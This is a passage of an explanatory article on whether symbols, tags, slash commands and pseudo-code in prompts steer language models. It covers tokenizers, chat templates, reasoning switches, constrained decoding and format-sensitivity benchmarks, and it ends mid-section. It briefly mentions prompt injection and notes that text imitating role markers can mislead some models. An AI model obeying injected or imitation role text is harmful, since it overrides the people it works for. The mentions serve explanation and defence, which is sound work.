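# Do special symbols and pseudo-code in prompts control what language models do?

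## How a prompt reaches the model, and what would count as control

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. Most people write their prompts in ordinary sentences. Many also add technical-looking marks, such as tags in angle brackets, words in capital letters, arrows, pseudo-code (an outline of a program, written for people to read), and sometimes a command language they invented themselves. Many of them believe that these marks steer a model in ways that plain words cannot.

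Whether a mark in a prompt steers the model depends on the mark and on what "steer" means. One tag may trigger software that does the same thing every time, while another that looks the same on screen may have no more effect than a stray character. This section therefore starts with the route a prompt takes from the keyboard to the model.

### From text to tokens

Take this prompt, which holds a tag, a word in capitals and an arrow:

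```
<task>Translate into French. NEVER explain.</task> cheese →
```

In most applications, a program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's line with other text to build the full prompt. It may put a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and earlier messages in front of the line. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt construction, answer processing and calling outside tools among the harness's jobs.

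The program then joins everything using a chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that the program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The template writes the messages one after another with markers between them, such as one that opens the user's turn. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the program omits it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because the model only continues a sequence.

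A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed list, and replaces each with its number. The list is usually built by byte-pair encoding, which *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains step by step. The procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes as tokens, finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. In a toy example, three merges shorten the string "aaabdaaabac" from eleven tokens to five. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

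The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turns "Hello world!" into the numbers 9906, 1917 and 0, according to *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), a post on John D. Cook's blog. The number 1917 stands for "world" with a space in front of it; "World" at the start of a sentence is 10343. The exclamation mark is 0, and a lone opening angle bracket is 27 under the same scheme, with nothing in the number to mark it as the start of a tag.

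A tokenizer might cut the example like this (the bars are only there to show the cuts):

```
< | task | > | Translate | into | French | . | NEVER | explain | . | </ | task | > | cheese | →
```

Tokenizers differ in exactly where they split text, but a complete tag is not normally one token. *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) describes tokenizers with common HTML and XML pieces added deliberately, since byte-pair encoding on general text might not have produced them. Capitalizing text changes the token numbers and often the token count. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), putting whole inputs into capitals raised the token count for one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by almost 8 percent. Most characters beyond the plain keyboard set take two or three tokens in the older OpenAI tokenizer, according to *chatgpt tokens and unicode* (2025), a companion post on Cook's blog.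 An arrow occupies three bytes, so it can take at most three tokens.

The template's markers go through the same process. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says that the count for a complete request includes formatting tokens for message roles and boundaries. The model receives one sequence of numbers, which represents the tag, the capitals and the arrow along with everything else.

### From tokens to the next word

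Each number picks out a row in a large table. The row is a vector, a long list of values set by training. From here on, the model works only with vectors, which pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes a score for each earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix in information from the earlier tokens. The vector at the last token can therefore carry traces of "French", "cheese", "NEVER" and the arrow. If a mark has any effect inside the model, it does so in these layers, by changing the vectors and the attention weights.

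At the end the model computes a score *z* for every token on its list and converts the scores into probabilities:

```
p(next token = v) = exp(z_v) / sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u
```

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the row, and runs the model again to get the next one. For the cheese prompt, a capable model will put most of the probability on the beginning of "fromage" and a little on everything else, including the openings of sentences that explain the translation. The word NEVER can make an explanation very unlikely but not impossible, because the exponential function is always above zero and so every token keeps some probability.

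A prompt leaves the model's weights, the values set by training, unchanged from one call to the next (*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, 2026). A rule typed into a conversation can therefore act only while its tokens, or some summary of them, are still in the model's input.

No parser executes the marks at any point on this route. A parser is a program that reads code by a fixed grammar and rejects whatever breaks it. If the closing tag in the example loses its slash, an XML parser stops with an error, but the language model still produces probabilities. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts in general have no syntax to check, because any character is valid in them. It says that chat templates, too, do not by themselves "impose execution semantics". It adds that a parser keeps a stack, a running record of the brackets still open,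 whereas a language model has no such mechanism and works through the tokens in sequence.

The marks can still affect what a model does. Training on millions of web pages can teach it to treat the text between two matching tags as a unit, much as a parser would. But learned behavior like this sometimes fails, and someone has to measure how often.

### Influence, control and guarantee

Claims about prompt syntax tend to conflate three effects of very different strength. A mark has *influence* if adding it changes the output. It gives *control* if it reliably changes the output in the intended way because of what the mark means. It gives a *guarantee* if the output cannot differ from what was intended.

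A prompt can easily influence a model's output, because any change to the tokens, even an extra space, changes the vectors and so, nearly always, the probabilities. Ordinary software can offer guarantees. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of parameterised database queries. The program hands over the user's text separately from the command, so the database engine can never treat that text as an instruction. Inside a language model, by contrast, "there is only ever 'next token'". A guarantee about a model's output has to come from outside the model, for example from software that blocks every token that would break a required format.

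Control lies between the two, and it is what most people who write in tags and arrows hope for. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies the formal engineering meaning of the word to generative models. It separates three assumptions that users make without noticing. Reachability means that, from a given starting text, some input exists that produces the desired output. Controllability means that this holds from every starting text. Calibration means that the output is a direct function of the input, so that asking for more yields more. The experiments found current models "seldom controllable on simple tasks", so it is better to test for control than to assume it. The definitions do not cover why an input works, though. A tag could steer a model only through its length, so anyone who wants to know whether the syntax matters has to separate the effect of the syntax from the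 effect of length.

A fair test of a mark therefore has three parts. First, the intended change must occur when the mark is added and nothing else changes. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a set-up in which only the prompt varies, while the model, the input, the way of picking tokens and the output format stay the same. Second, the change must repeat across runs and across different inputs. Third, it must disappear when a meaningless symbol replaces the mark.

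Cheng and colleagues prove a bound that gives a rough idea of how many times a tester needs to run a prompt. If there are *N* possible outcomes, seeing every one that occurs with probability *p* or more, with at most a δ chance of missing any, takes about log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*) independent samples, and never fewer than *N*. With two outcomes, an explanation or none, and a 5 percent chance of error, 72 runs are enough to catch a failure that happens one time in twenty, and 368 are enough to catch one that happens one time in a hundred. Three successful tries in a chat window are therefore very weak evidence that a prompt controls the output, and no number of runs can guarantee that it always will.

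### The meaningless-symbol control

People most often leave out the last part of the test. *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages* (van Gassen, 2026) gives a clear example of it. Each task came in three versions: one with instructions in prose, one with the same instructions in mathematical symbols such as ∈ (belongs to) and ⇒ (implies), and a control that kept the structure of the symbolic version but replaced the operators with ⊙, ⊗ and ⊕. If the control works as well as the real symbols, the effect comes from the look of mathematics rather than the symbols' meaning.

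In the cheese prompt, the control replaces the arrow with a meaningless symbol, so the line ends in "cheese ⊙". If the model still answers "fromage", the arrow was unnecessary, since the words "Translate into French" were enough. A tester can isolate the arrow's effect only in a prompt with no other cue to translate. Capitals have no meaningless equivalent, but a tester can move them to the wrong words, as Dillitzer and colleagues did when they capitalised the surrounding text and left the important phrase in lower case.

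Comparisons of this kind go back at least to *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), which found that the models of the time learned just as fast from many irrelevant or misleading instructions as from good ones. More recently, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a small French-only model on English questions preceded by a short French–English word list, and scores seemed to rise by 5 to 9 percentage points. Part of that rise came from an unintended change to the answer template. With the template held constant, the list raised scores by 2.33 points and a list of unrelated words raised them by 2.60, so the vocabulary itself had contributed nothing.

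*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) therefore recommends a placebo of equal length as "a default control rather than an afterthought". Such a placebo is hard to build. An early version of van Gassen's control left in some of the real operators, and its outputs looked misleadingly like those from prose until van Gassen found the bug. The pilot placebo in *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, had the opposite fault and destroyed the task along with the content. Even a careful control is approximate. Van Gassen matched lengths by counting the pieces of text between spaces, a count that may differ from the number of tokens the model receives, and ⊗ and ⊕ do have meanings in some branches of mathematics.

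### Five ways a mark can relate to behaviour

Software may act on a mark before the prompt reaches the model. A company's saved prompt for thank-you letters might contain `{{first_name}}`, which a program replaces with "Maria", so the model never receives the braces. This substitution is as dependable as any other code, but the text the model then writes about Maria is less dependable.

Training may have given the mark a fixed meaning. For example, a marker that chatbot users don't see shows the model where their message ends. Such meanings are specific to each model. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers.

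Many marks work, when they do, because the model learned their conventional use from ordinary text. The arrow in "Paris → Lyon" needs no explanation in a travel plan, because itineraries and timetables have used arrows this way for decades. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) argues that such conventions depend on how many examples of them the training data held. An arrow with one common use should then be more reliable than a symbol whose meaning varies by field.

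The prompt itself can define a mark. For example, someone planning a dinner might write "a star after a name means vegetarian", list the guests and ask for a menu. In this case, the meaningless-symbol control of replacing the star with ⊙ throughout, including in the definition, should change nothing, so it is more informative to compare the prompt with a version that lacks the definition. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a pattern that a prompt teaches by example. If the word "twice" in the pattern is replaced with the nonsense string "GBq3", a model that is really following the pattern should still produce the same answer. Invented prompt languages that come with a key also define their symbols in the prompt, and van Gassen objects that their successes mix the effect of the symbols with the effect of the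 explanation.

The mark may also have no specific effect. If someone puts a row of diamonds at the top of a prompt in the hope of sharper answers, the added tokens shift the probabilities. The answer may well be different, and occasionally better, but any other row of ornaments would have done the same.

Only software can guarantee an effect, and only for the step it carries out. Marks that depend on training, convention or a definition in the prompt can at most control what the model does, and ornaments can only influence it. The characters alone don't show which case applies. A harness might cut out whatever is between `<task>` and `</task>`, a developer might train a model on that tag, and a third system might rely only on the tag's resemblance to HTML.

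## Symbols whose meaning is fixed by software or training

A few symbols do control what a model does, because a programmer wrote code that looks for them or the model's makers trained it to respond to them. Developers can also control the output without changing the prompt by blocking unwanted tokens as the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding.

### Marks that a program acts on

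Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, accepts commands that begin with a slash. Typing `/model sonnet`, for example, changes which model answers from then on. The harness makes this change without involving the model. According to Anthropic's reference page *Commands*, Claude Code recognises a command only at the start of a message, so "could you run /model sonnet" is sent to the model as ordinary text.

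Not every slash command runs its own code. Anthropic's developer documentation separates built-in commands such as `/compact`, whose logic is coded into the program, from entries such as `/code-review`, which are stored prompts. Typing `/code-review` gives the model written instructions, which it may follow well or badly, like any others. Even `/compact`, which shortens a long conversation to a summary, guarantees only that the summarising takes place, because a model still writes the summary.

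In *Claude Code* (April 2025), the programmer and blogger Willison quoted a new guide from Anthropic that recommended the phrases "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink". Each gave the model a larger thinking budget, meaning more tokens for written reasoning before the answer. Willison wondered whether this was a feature of the model or of Claude Code, and it turned out to be Claude Code. Decode Claude's blog post *UltraThink is Dead. Long Live Extended Thinking* shows a simplified version of the code, which searched the prompt for the string "ultrathink" and, if it found it, set the budget to 31,999 tokens. The search ignored the rest of the sentence, so "there is no need to ultrathink" would have raised the budget too.

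The same post reported that Anthropic had since deprecated the keyword. According to *Claude Code's 'Ultrathink' Is Back, and It's the Single Best Power-User Trick*, on the website AI Productivity, the keyword came back in version 2.1.68 after users complained about a lower default level of reasoning. Anthropic's *Model configuration* gives the current rules. When Claude Code finds the word, it adds an instruction to the model's input. In recent versions, the word can also raise that turn to "xhigh", the second-highest of five effort levels, if the user types it in the terminal and has chosen one of four recent models. The word then lights up in rainbow colours. It stays plain inside quotation marks, brackets or a file path, or when an administrator has capped the effort level below xhigh. Claude Code now treats "think hard", which had its own budget in 2025, as ordinary text.

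The rainbow is useful because it shows the user that the software has recognized the word, which few other prompt tricks do. However, it confirms only a setting, the effort level, which Anthropic's guidance for developers says is sent to the model in a separate field of the request, outside the prompt text. How much the model then reasons at each step depends on its training and on the task. Anthropic also warns that the same level name stands for different underlying values in different models.

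### How training gives a mark its meaning

An early model makes the mechanism easy to see. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and put a control code in front of every training passage. The code named the source or type of the passage, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The model thus learned the probability of a text *x* given a code *c*, one token at a time:

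```
p(x | c) = p(x_1 | c) · p(x_2 | x_1, c) · ... · p(x_n | x_1 ... x_n-1, c)
```

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that half of the passages beginning "A knife" are horror stories and half are product reviews. Without a code, the best the model can do is give each kind a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69, at the point where the two kinds start to differ. If the model uses the code, it can give the right kind a probability of 0.99 and cut that loss to about 0.01. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so over many examples the vector for "Horror" starts to make horror text more likely. If codes were placed at random, they would not help the model predict the text, so training would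 give them no meaning.

In the samples that Keskar and colleagues printed, "A knife" under the code Horror leads to a scream and a weeping spider. Under Reviews it leads to a tool that "does the job well" and a rating of 4.0. These are single samples, so they don't show how often the effect fails. CTRL had codes for only five of the seven topics needed for a comparison in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which presented a rival method. None of its roughly 50 codes covered the military or space. Web addresses were more flexible. Many training passages began with one, so the model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows, and Keskar and colleagues could steer it with addresses they had made up.

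Developers now mostly add such marks later, by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The training computation is the same, and the mark acquires a meaning because it helps the model predict the rest of the example.

### Role markers and their look-alikes

The markers in chat templates are the most widely used symbols of this kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the chat format of two models that anyone can download. OpenAI added special tokens for this format to an existing tokenizer, bringing its vocabulary to 201,088 tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and ordinary keywords between them name its author, such as the user or the assistant. Each message the model writes also has a channel label: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls and "final" for the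 answer. The models learned to write these labels, which software can use to decide what to show the user. The models were also trained to give some roles priority over others, though this training doesn't guarantee that they will.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists differences among current templates. If a developer supplies no system prompt, Granite-4.2's template opens with an empty system turn, while Apertus's inserts a default message with the day's date. One DeepSeek model receives its system text without a role marker. OpenAI calls its format "critical" for getting the best out of gpt-oss. This makes sense because a different layout would give the model input unlike its training examples.

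Typing the characters of a role marker into a chat window usually has none of the marker's effect. Hind and colleagues describe a special token as a string that the tokenizer treats as one indivisible unit with its own number. Chat software normally inserts that unit itself and processes the user's words as ordinary text, so the same characters typed by a user are split into several ordinary tokens. The two versions look identical on screen, but training tied the behaviour to the special token's number, which the typed version does not contain. Even so, text can imitate role markers well enough to mislead some models.

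### Switches for reasoning

Other trained switches are ordinary text, so anyone can type them. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, and a user can choose by adding `/no_think` or `/think` to a message. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained this behavior into the larger models by fine-tuning them on examples of both modes. Responses to messages with `/think` began with a block of reasoning, which was left empty in responses to messages with `/no_think`. Some of the reasoning examples had no flag, which made reasoning the default. In longer conversations, the developers inserted several flags at random and used the last one to determine the mode of each response.

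After this fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 on conversations with randomly placed flags. The score rose to 98.9 after reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens responses that earn a reward. Obeying the flags was one of the things rewarded. If the score is the percentage of correct switches, roughly one in ninety still goes wrong. The developers ran this test themselves, but it has a good control. The two flags look much alike and call for opposite behaviour, so the model cannot be reacting merely to something that resembles a command.

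The spelling is arbitrary. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a model from another company, has a similar switch, but its template adds `/nothink`, without the underscore, to the user's messages.

Developers can also turn off Qwen3's reasoning with a switch in the chat template. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the template then writes an empty reasoning block into the assistant's turn before the model starts. The model continues from a point where the reasoning is already over. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) prints both versions of a prompt requesting a poem about the ocean. They differ only in the empty block and the blank space around it.

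Those few tokens can change the model's scores a great deal. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.4 percent with reasoning and 31.0 percent without. But on a test of writing to a requested length, it scored 73.5 with reasoning and 87.3 without. The developers can also use software to cut off the reasoning at a set length and insert a sentence to the effect that time is short and the model must answer now. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning, although nobody trained it specifically to do so.

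A line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", sets how much OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason. OpenAI trained the models on three levels, and higher levels produce longer reasoning on average. The larger model solved 50.4 percent of the 2025 AIME problems at low, 80.0 percent at medium and 92.5 percent at high. But more reasoning does not always help. In a simulation of airline customer service, the smaller model scored 32.0 at low, 42.6 at medium and 38.0 at high.

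The line influences how much the model reasons but doesn't fix the amount. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in model answers, the larger gpt-oss model averaged 86 tokens of reasoning at medium and 24 at low. At low, at least half of its answers had no reasoning at all. By contrast, OpenAI reports that the smaller model averaged more than 20,000 tokens on AIME problems.

The line also does not carry over to other models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) covers 15 downloadable models, six of which have an adjustable reasoning effort: the two gpt-oss models, two versions of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Inkling. The DeepSeek and GLM models offer "high" and "max", while Inkling has a continuous scale. DeepSeek V4 therefore has no "low" level to match "Reasoning: low" in a prompt, though the line may still work as a plain request.

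### Blocking tokens that break a format

However much a model is trained on a mark, every other token keeps some probability. Constrained decoding can reduce that probability to zero. Hind and colleagues compare the technique to a validating filter, which works with any model and needs no training. The developer supplies a rule, often a schema for JSON, a common data notation. The schema lists the fields that a piece of JSON must have and the type of value in each.

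Suppose a program asks a model for the year in which people first landed on the Moon. The schema demands one field, `year`, containing a whole number. The model has written this much:

```
{"year":
```

The table gives made-up probabilities for the next token, and treats each year as a single token to keep the example short.

| Next token | Model's probability | Fits the schema? | Probability after filtering |
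|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (starts a piece of text) | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| `July` | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| `1969` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `1968` | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |

The filter sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity. Its exponential is then exactly zero, so the software can never pick it. The remaining probabilities are divided by their sum, here 0.40, so that they add up to one again:

```
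p'(v) = p(v) / sum of p(u) over all allowed tokens u     if v is allowed
p'(v) = 0                                                otherwise
```

The filter repeats this at every step until the closing brace. The result is certain to fit the schema unless the answer reaches a length limit first. A model that is only asked for JSON sometimes returns something else.

But the wrong year also fits the schema, and its probability has risen from 10 to 25 percent. The filter checks only that the value is a whole number, so it can't rule out a wrong year for the Moon landing. The filter can even force an error. If the program asks when people first landed on Venus, a good model might put 95 percent of its probability on "never" or on an empty value. The schema forbids both, so the filter scales the remaining 5 percent up to 100, and the model has to name a year. A developer can prevent this by allowing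 an empty value in the schema.

OpenAI's model card includes a sample function call that is correctly formatted but names the wrong function. The prompt defines `get_current_weather`, but the reply calls `get_weather`, which does not exist. The call has the proper layout and well-formed JSON, so a filter that checked only the JSON would accept it. The mismatch may be a slip by whoever prepared the example.

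### LLMON, a markup language of reserved tokens

LLMON, which Hind and colleagues at IBM presented in March 2026, combines reserved tokens, training and filtering. Four of its six special tokens open and close tags, and the other two connect the parts of a tag's name. A developer can use them to label one stretch of a prompt as an instruction and another as data, and to add an "exec" tag that names the instruction to carry out. One example contains three instructions: list five fruits, calculate 12 + 8 and write a haiku about the ocean. The exec tag points to the sum, so the model should answer 20 and ignore the other two instructions.

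The team fine-tuned two models of about three billion parameters on up to 3.4 million examples in this notation, then tested the models on 100 prompts that contained several instructions, with another language model as the judge. The fine-tuned models scored between 83 and 88 percent. Versions fine-tuned on the same data in an ordinary chat format scored 0.0 and 0.4 percent.

The gap is less impressive than it looks because the models in the comparison had never been taught what the exec tag means. The result confirms that training can give a new notation a dependable meaning, but not that the tokens have to be reserved, because Hind and colleagues did not train a model on the same examples with ordinary typed tags. Training on the smallest set, about a twelfth the size of the full one, gave slightly better results, though with 100 prompts a difference of four or five points may be chance.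 Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 18 points in both models after the full training. Training with the ordinary chat format caused a similar drop, so the notation is probably not the cause.

In a second experiment, the team used a program instead of training the models. The program read the exec tag and masked the other instructions, so the models could not attend to them while writing their answers. This resembles constrained decoding, except that the software blocks part of the input instead of part of the output. Across three models, scores rose from 41–43 percent to 69–72 percent. The models still lost more than a quarter of the marks, even though the mask fully controlled which instructions they could draw on.

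## How much formatting alone changes test results

Most marks in prompts trigger no code, and models have no special training to respond to them. A colon after a heading, a blank line between two examples, or numbers instead of letters in a list should not change the answer. Researchers test this by changing only the layout of a test and comparing the scores. Some of the differences they report are very large, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

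These measurements also give a baseline for testing symbols in prompts. If a meaningless colon can move a score by five points, a five-point gain after adding an arrow is poor evidence that the model responded to the arrow's meaning.

### Formats with the same meaning

The best-known numbers are from 2023. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a label, a separator and a slot for text. This format has two fields:

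```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>
```

The labels are "Passage" and "Answer", the separator is a colon with a space, and a double bar joins the fields. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same fields with the same labels in the same order. They may differ in separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of numbering. The grammar can therefore turn the format above into this one:

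```
PASSAGE - <text>
ANSWER - <text>
```

The team took 53 tasks in which the model has to pick from a fixed set of answers, and tried ten random formats on each. Every prompt contained an instruction and one or five solved examples, known as few-shot examples, which stayed the same from format to format. The team then calculated the spread for each task:

```
spread = highest accuracy over all formats − lowest accuracy over all formats
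```

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by as much as 76 points between two equivalent formats. When the team searched through 320 formats, the larger LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better, with a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. These figures depend on how many formats the researchers try, because an extra format can widen the gap but not narrow it. Going from ten formats to twenty would add at least five points to the spread on about 17 percent of the tasks.

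In one task the model reads a short passage and decides whether it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3 percent when the prompt used the labels `passage:` and `answer:`, and 82.6 percent when the two colons were removed. Random guessing would give about 25 percent, so with the colons the model was not just guessing at random. Perhaps they led it to give nearly every passage the same answer, which was rarely right.

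A format that works better on one model often works worse on another, so these results don't show that colons are bad. When one format beat another on one model, the same order held on a second model in only 56 to 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers also made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases. Chance would produce the same rate, because three numbers in random order are rising or falling in two of their six possible arrangements. If changing one symbol improves a prompt, that gives little reason to expect that a second change of the same kind will help.

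These results show that formatting influences a model without giving the prompt writer control over it. A simple classifier could identify which of ten formats a prompt had used from LLaMA-2-7B's internal vectors with at least 98 percent accuracy, so the formats clearly affected the model's internal state. But their effects on the score did not correspond to any meaning that a prompt writer could use.

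### One character between examples

A later experiment used a much smaller change. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried 30 of them, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. These are the results on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

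| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 65.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 60.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 | 80.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.97 | 78.59 | 45.6 |

Two characters, the question mark and the colon, account for most of GPT-4o's spread, which is the largest. The question mark gave 32.97 percent, the colon 48.89 and the exclamation mark 61.00, while the average over all 30 characters was 69.3. Without the question mark and the colon, the spread would be 17.6 points. Again, no character was good on every model. The exclamation mark scored below average on GPT-4o but gave the best score on three of the four open models.

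MMLU was also especially sensitive to formatting. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models ranged from 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gemma-2 scored between 79.0 and 81.4 percent with 29 of the characters and 65.0 percent with the question mark.

Su and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to name the separator in the prompt: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by" and then the character. Average scores rose in every case. The spread, which one can work out from their full results, did not always shrink:

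| Model and test | Average, unnamed → named | Spread, unnamed → named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 → 63.9 | 23.5 → 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.7 → 83.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

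The large gains on CommonsenseQA are hard to interpret. According to the team's instructions for repeating the experiment, the MMLU prompts already had an introductory sentence, and the team added the name of the separator to it. For CommonsenseQA, the team added the whole sentence, so the model may have improved simply because it learned that multiple-choice questions would follow. The experiment didn't test the same sentence with the wrong character, which would have settled the question. On MMLU, where the comparison is cleaner, two of the three models gained about three points.

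There is some evidence that the separator changes how a model processes the prompt. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B had to find a key in a list of pairs and return its value. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent, depending on the separator. The attention score for the right key was 25 percent higher with line breaks than with spaces. A plausible reason is that line breaks normally separate items in text, so a model that has learned this convention can use them to tell where one pair ends. Line breaks were also by far the most common separator in the public training set that the team examined.

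One result in the paper's appendix fits badly with its main message. The team tried to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with random separators, and fine-tuned a second copy normally for comparison. The random separators did not help. But the normally tuned copy scored between 57.0 and 58.1 on MMLU with all 30 characters, a spread of just over one point. The team does not report the model's scores before fine-tuning, so the cause of this stability is unclear. Still, the scores of a small model of that generation evidently did not have to swing by twenty points.

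### How a test decides that an answer is right

Benchmarks commonly mark answers automatically in one of two ways. In text matching, a program searches the model's reply for the right answer in an expected form. In probability ranking, the program compares the model's probabilities for the possible answers, such as the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", instead of reading a written reply, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

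Either method can mistake a change of style for a change of answer. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model would reply "The answer is B" under one layout and just "B" under another. With invented probabilities for the first token, ranking gives this result:

| First token | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 |

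Under layout 1, the program compares only the four letters, so it picks A and marks the model wrong. The model's full reply would have been right both times. A text-matching program that expects the reply to begin with the letter would have the opposite problem.

Sclar and colleagues used both methods. Their median spread of 7.5 points comes from probability ranking; with text matching, the medians ranged from 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. One small change, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by five points or more in 11 percent of cases under ranking and 24 percent under matching. Many of the failures under matching were replies that contained none of the valid options. The GPT-3.5 figures also come from text matching, because OpenAI did not give the team full access to the model's probabilities.

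Which format is better depends on how the researcher marks the answers, most clearly in the task about gender, profession, race and religion. Removing the colons in that task raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent under probability ranking but lowered it from 61.2 to 33.2 percent under text matching.

Su and colleagues ranked probabilities to score the open models, but they could not do this for GPT-4o, so they matched text instead. The standard search pattern failed to read GPT-4o's replies, so they wrote their own, which accepts a letter at the start of a reply or directly after words like "the correct answer is". As printed, the pattern doesn't allow for asterisks, so a correct reply would count as wrong if GPT-4o put the letter in bold, as chat models often do. The 45.6-point spread may therefore reflect a real collapse in performance, correct answers that the pattern missed, or both,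 and it is impossible to tell which from the published scores.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each under 12 templates. Then they marked the replies a second time, using another language model as judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

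On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability ranking ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point. The low of 25 percent is no better than guessing, likely because some templates asked for a reply such as "I have chosen option" followed by the letter. A bare letter is then an improbable first token, so ranking compares four small probabilities that have little to do with the answer the model would write.

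The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8. Sclar and colleagues had found their largest spreads in the same model family, so improvements in models alone don't explain the difference between the studies. Hua and colleagues also marked a mathematics benchmark with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as those from the language-model judge.

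The spreads in MMLU scores that Su and colleagues found across 30 separators are better read as upper limits until someone has a judge mark free replies under the same separators. Both they and Hua and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B with probability ranking, which Hua and colleagues showed can misjudge this model by more than 60 points. Hua and colleagues' results do not rule out a real separator effect, because they never varied the character between examples and their templates differ in wording as well as layout.

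### When the program cannot read the reply

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured the marking problem directly. The experiment, published in July 2026, put the same questions into five wrappers, templates that surround the question and prescribe the form of the answer. One asks for the bare answer and another for JSON, for example. Mehta recorded accuracy, *A*, and parseability, *P*, the share of replies from which a program could extract an answer at all. For a model *m*, a task *t* and wrappers *f*, the measures are:

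```
FSI(m, t)  = max over f of A(m, t, f) − min over f of A(m, t, f)
PSI(m, t)  = max over f of P(m, t, f) − min over f of P(m, t, f)
nFSI(m, t) = FSI(m, t) / (mean over f of A(m, t, f) + 0.000001)
```

The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the same as the spread defined by Sclar and colleagues. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same quantity for readable replies. The normalised version, nFSI, divides FSI by average accuracy, so a ten-point spread counts for more in a model that scores 20 percent than in one that scores 80 percent. A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

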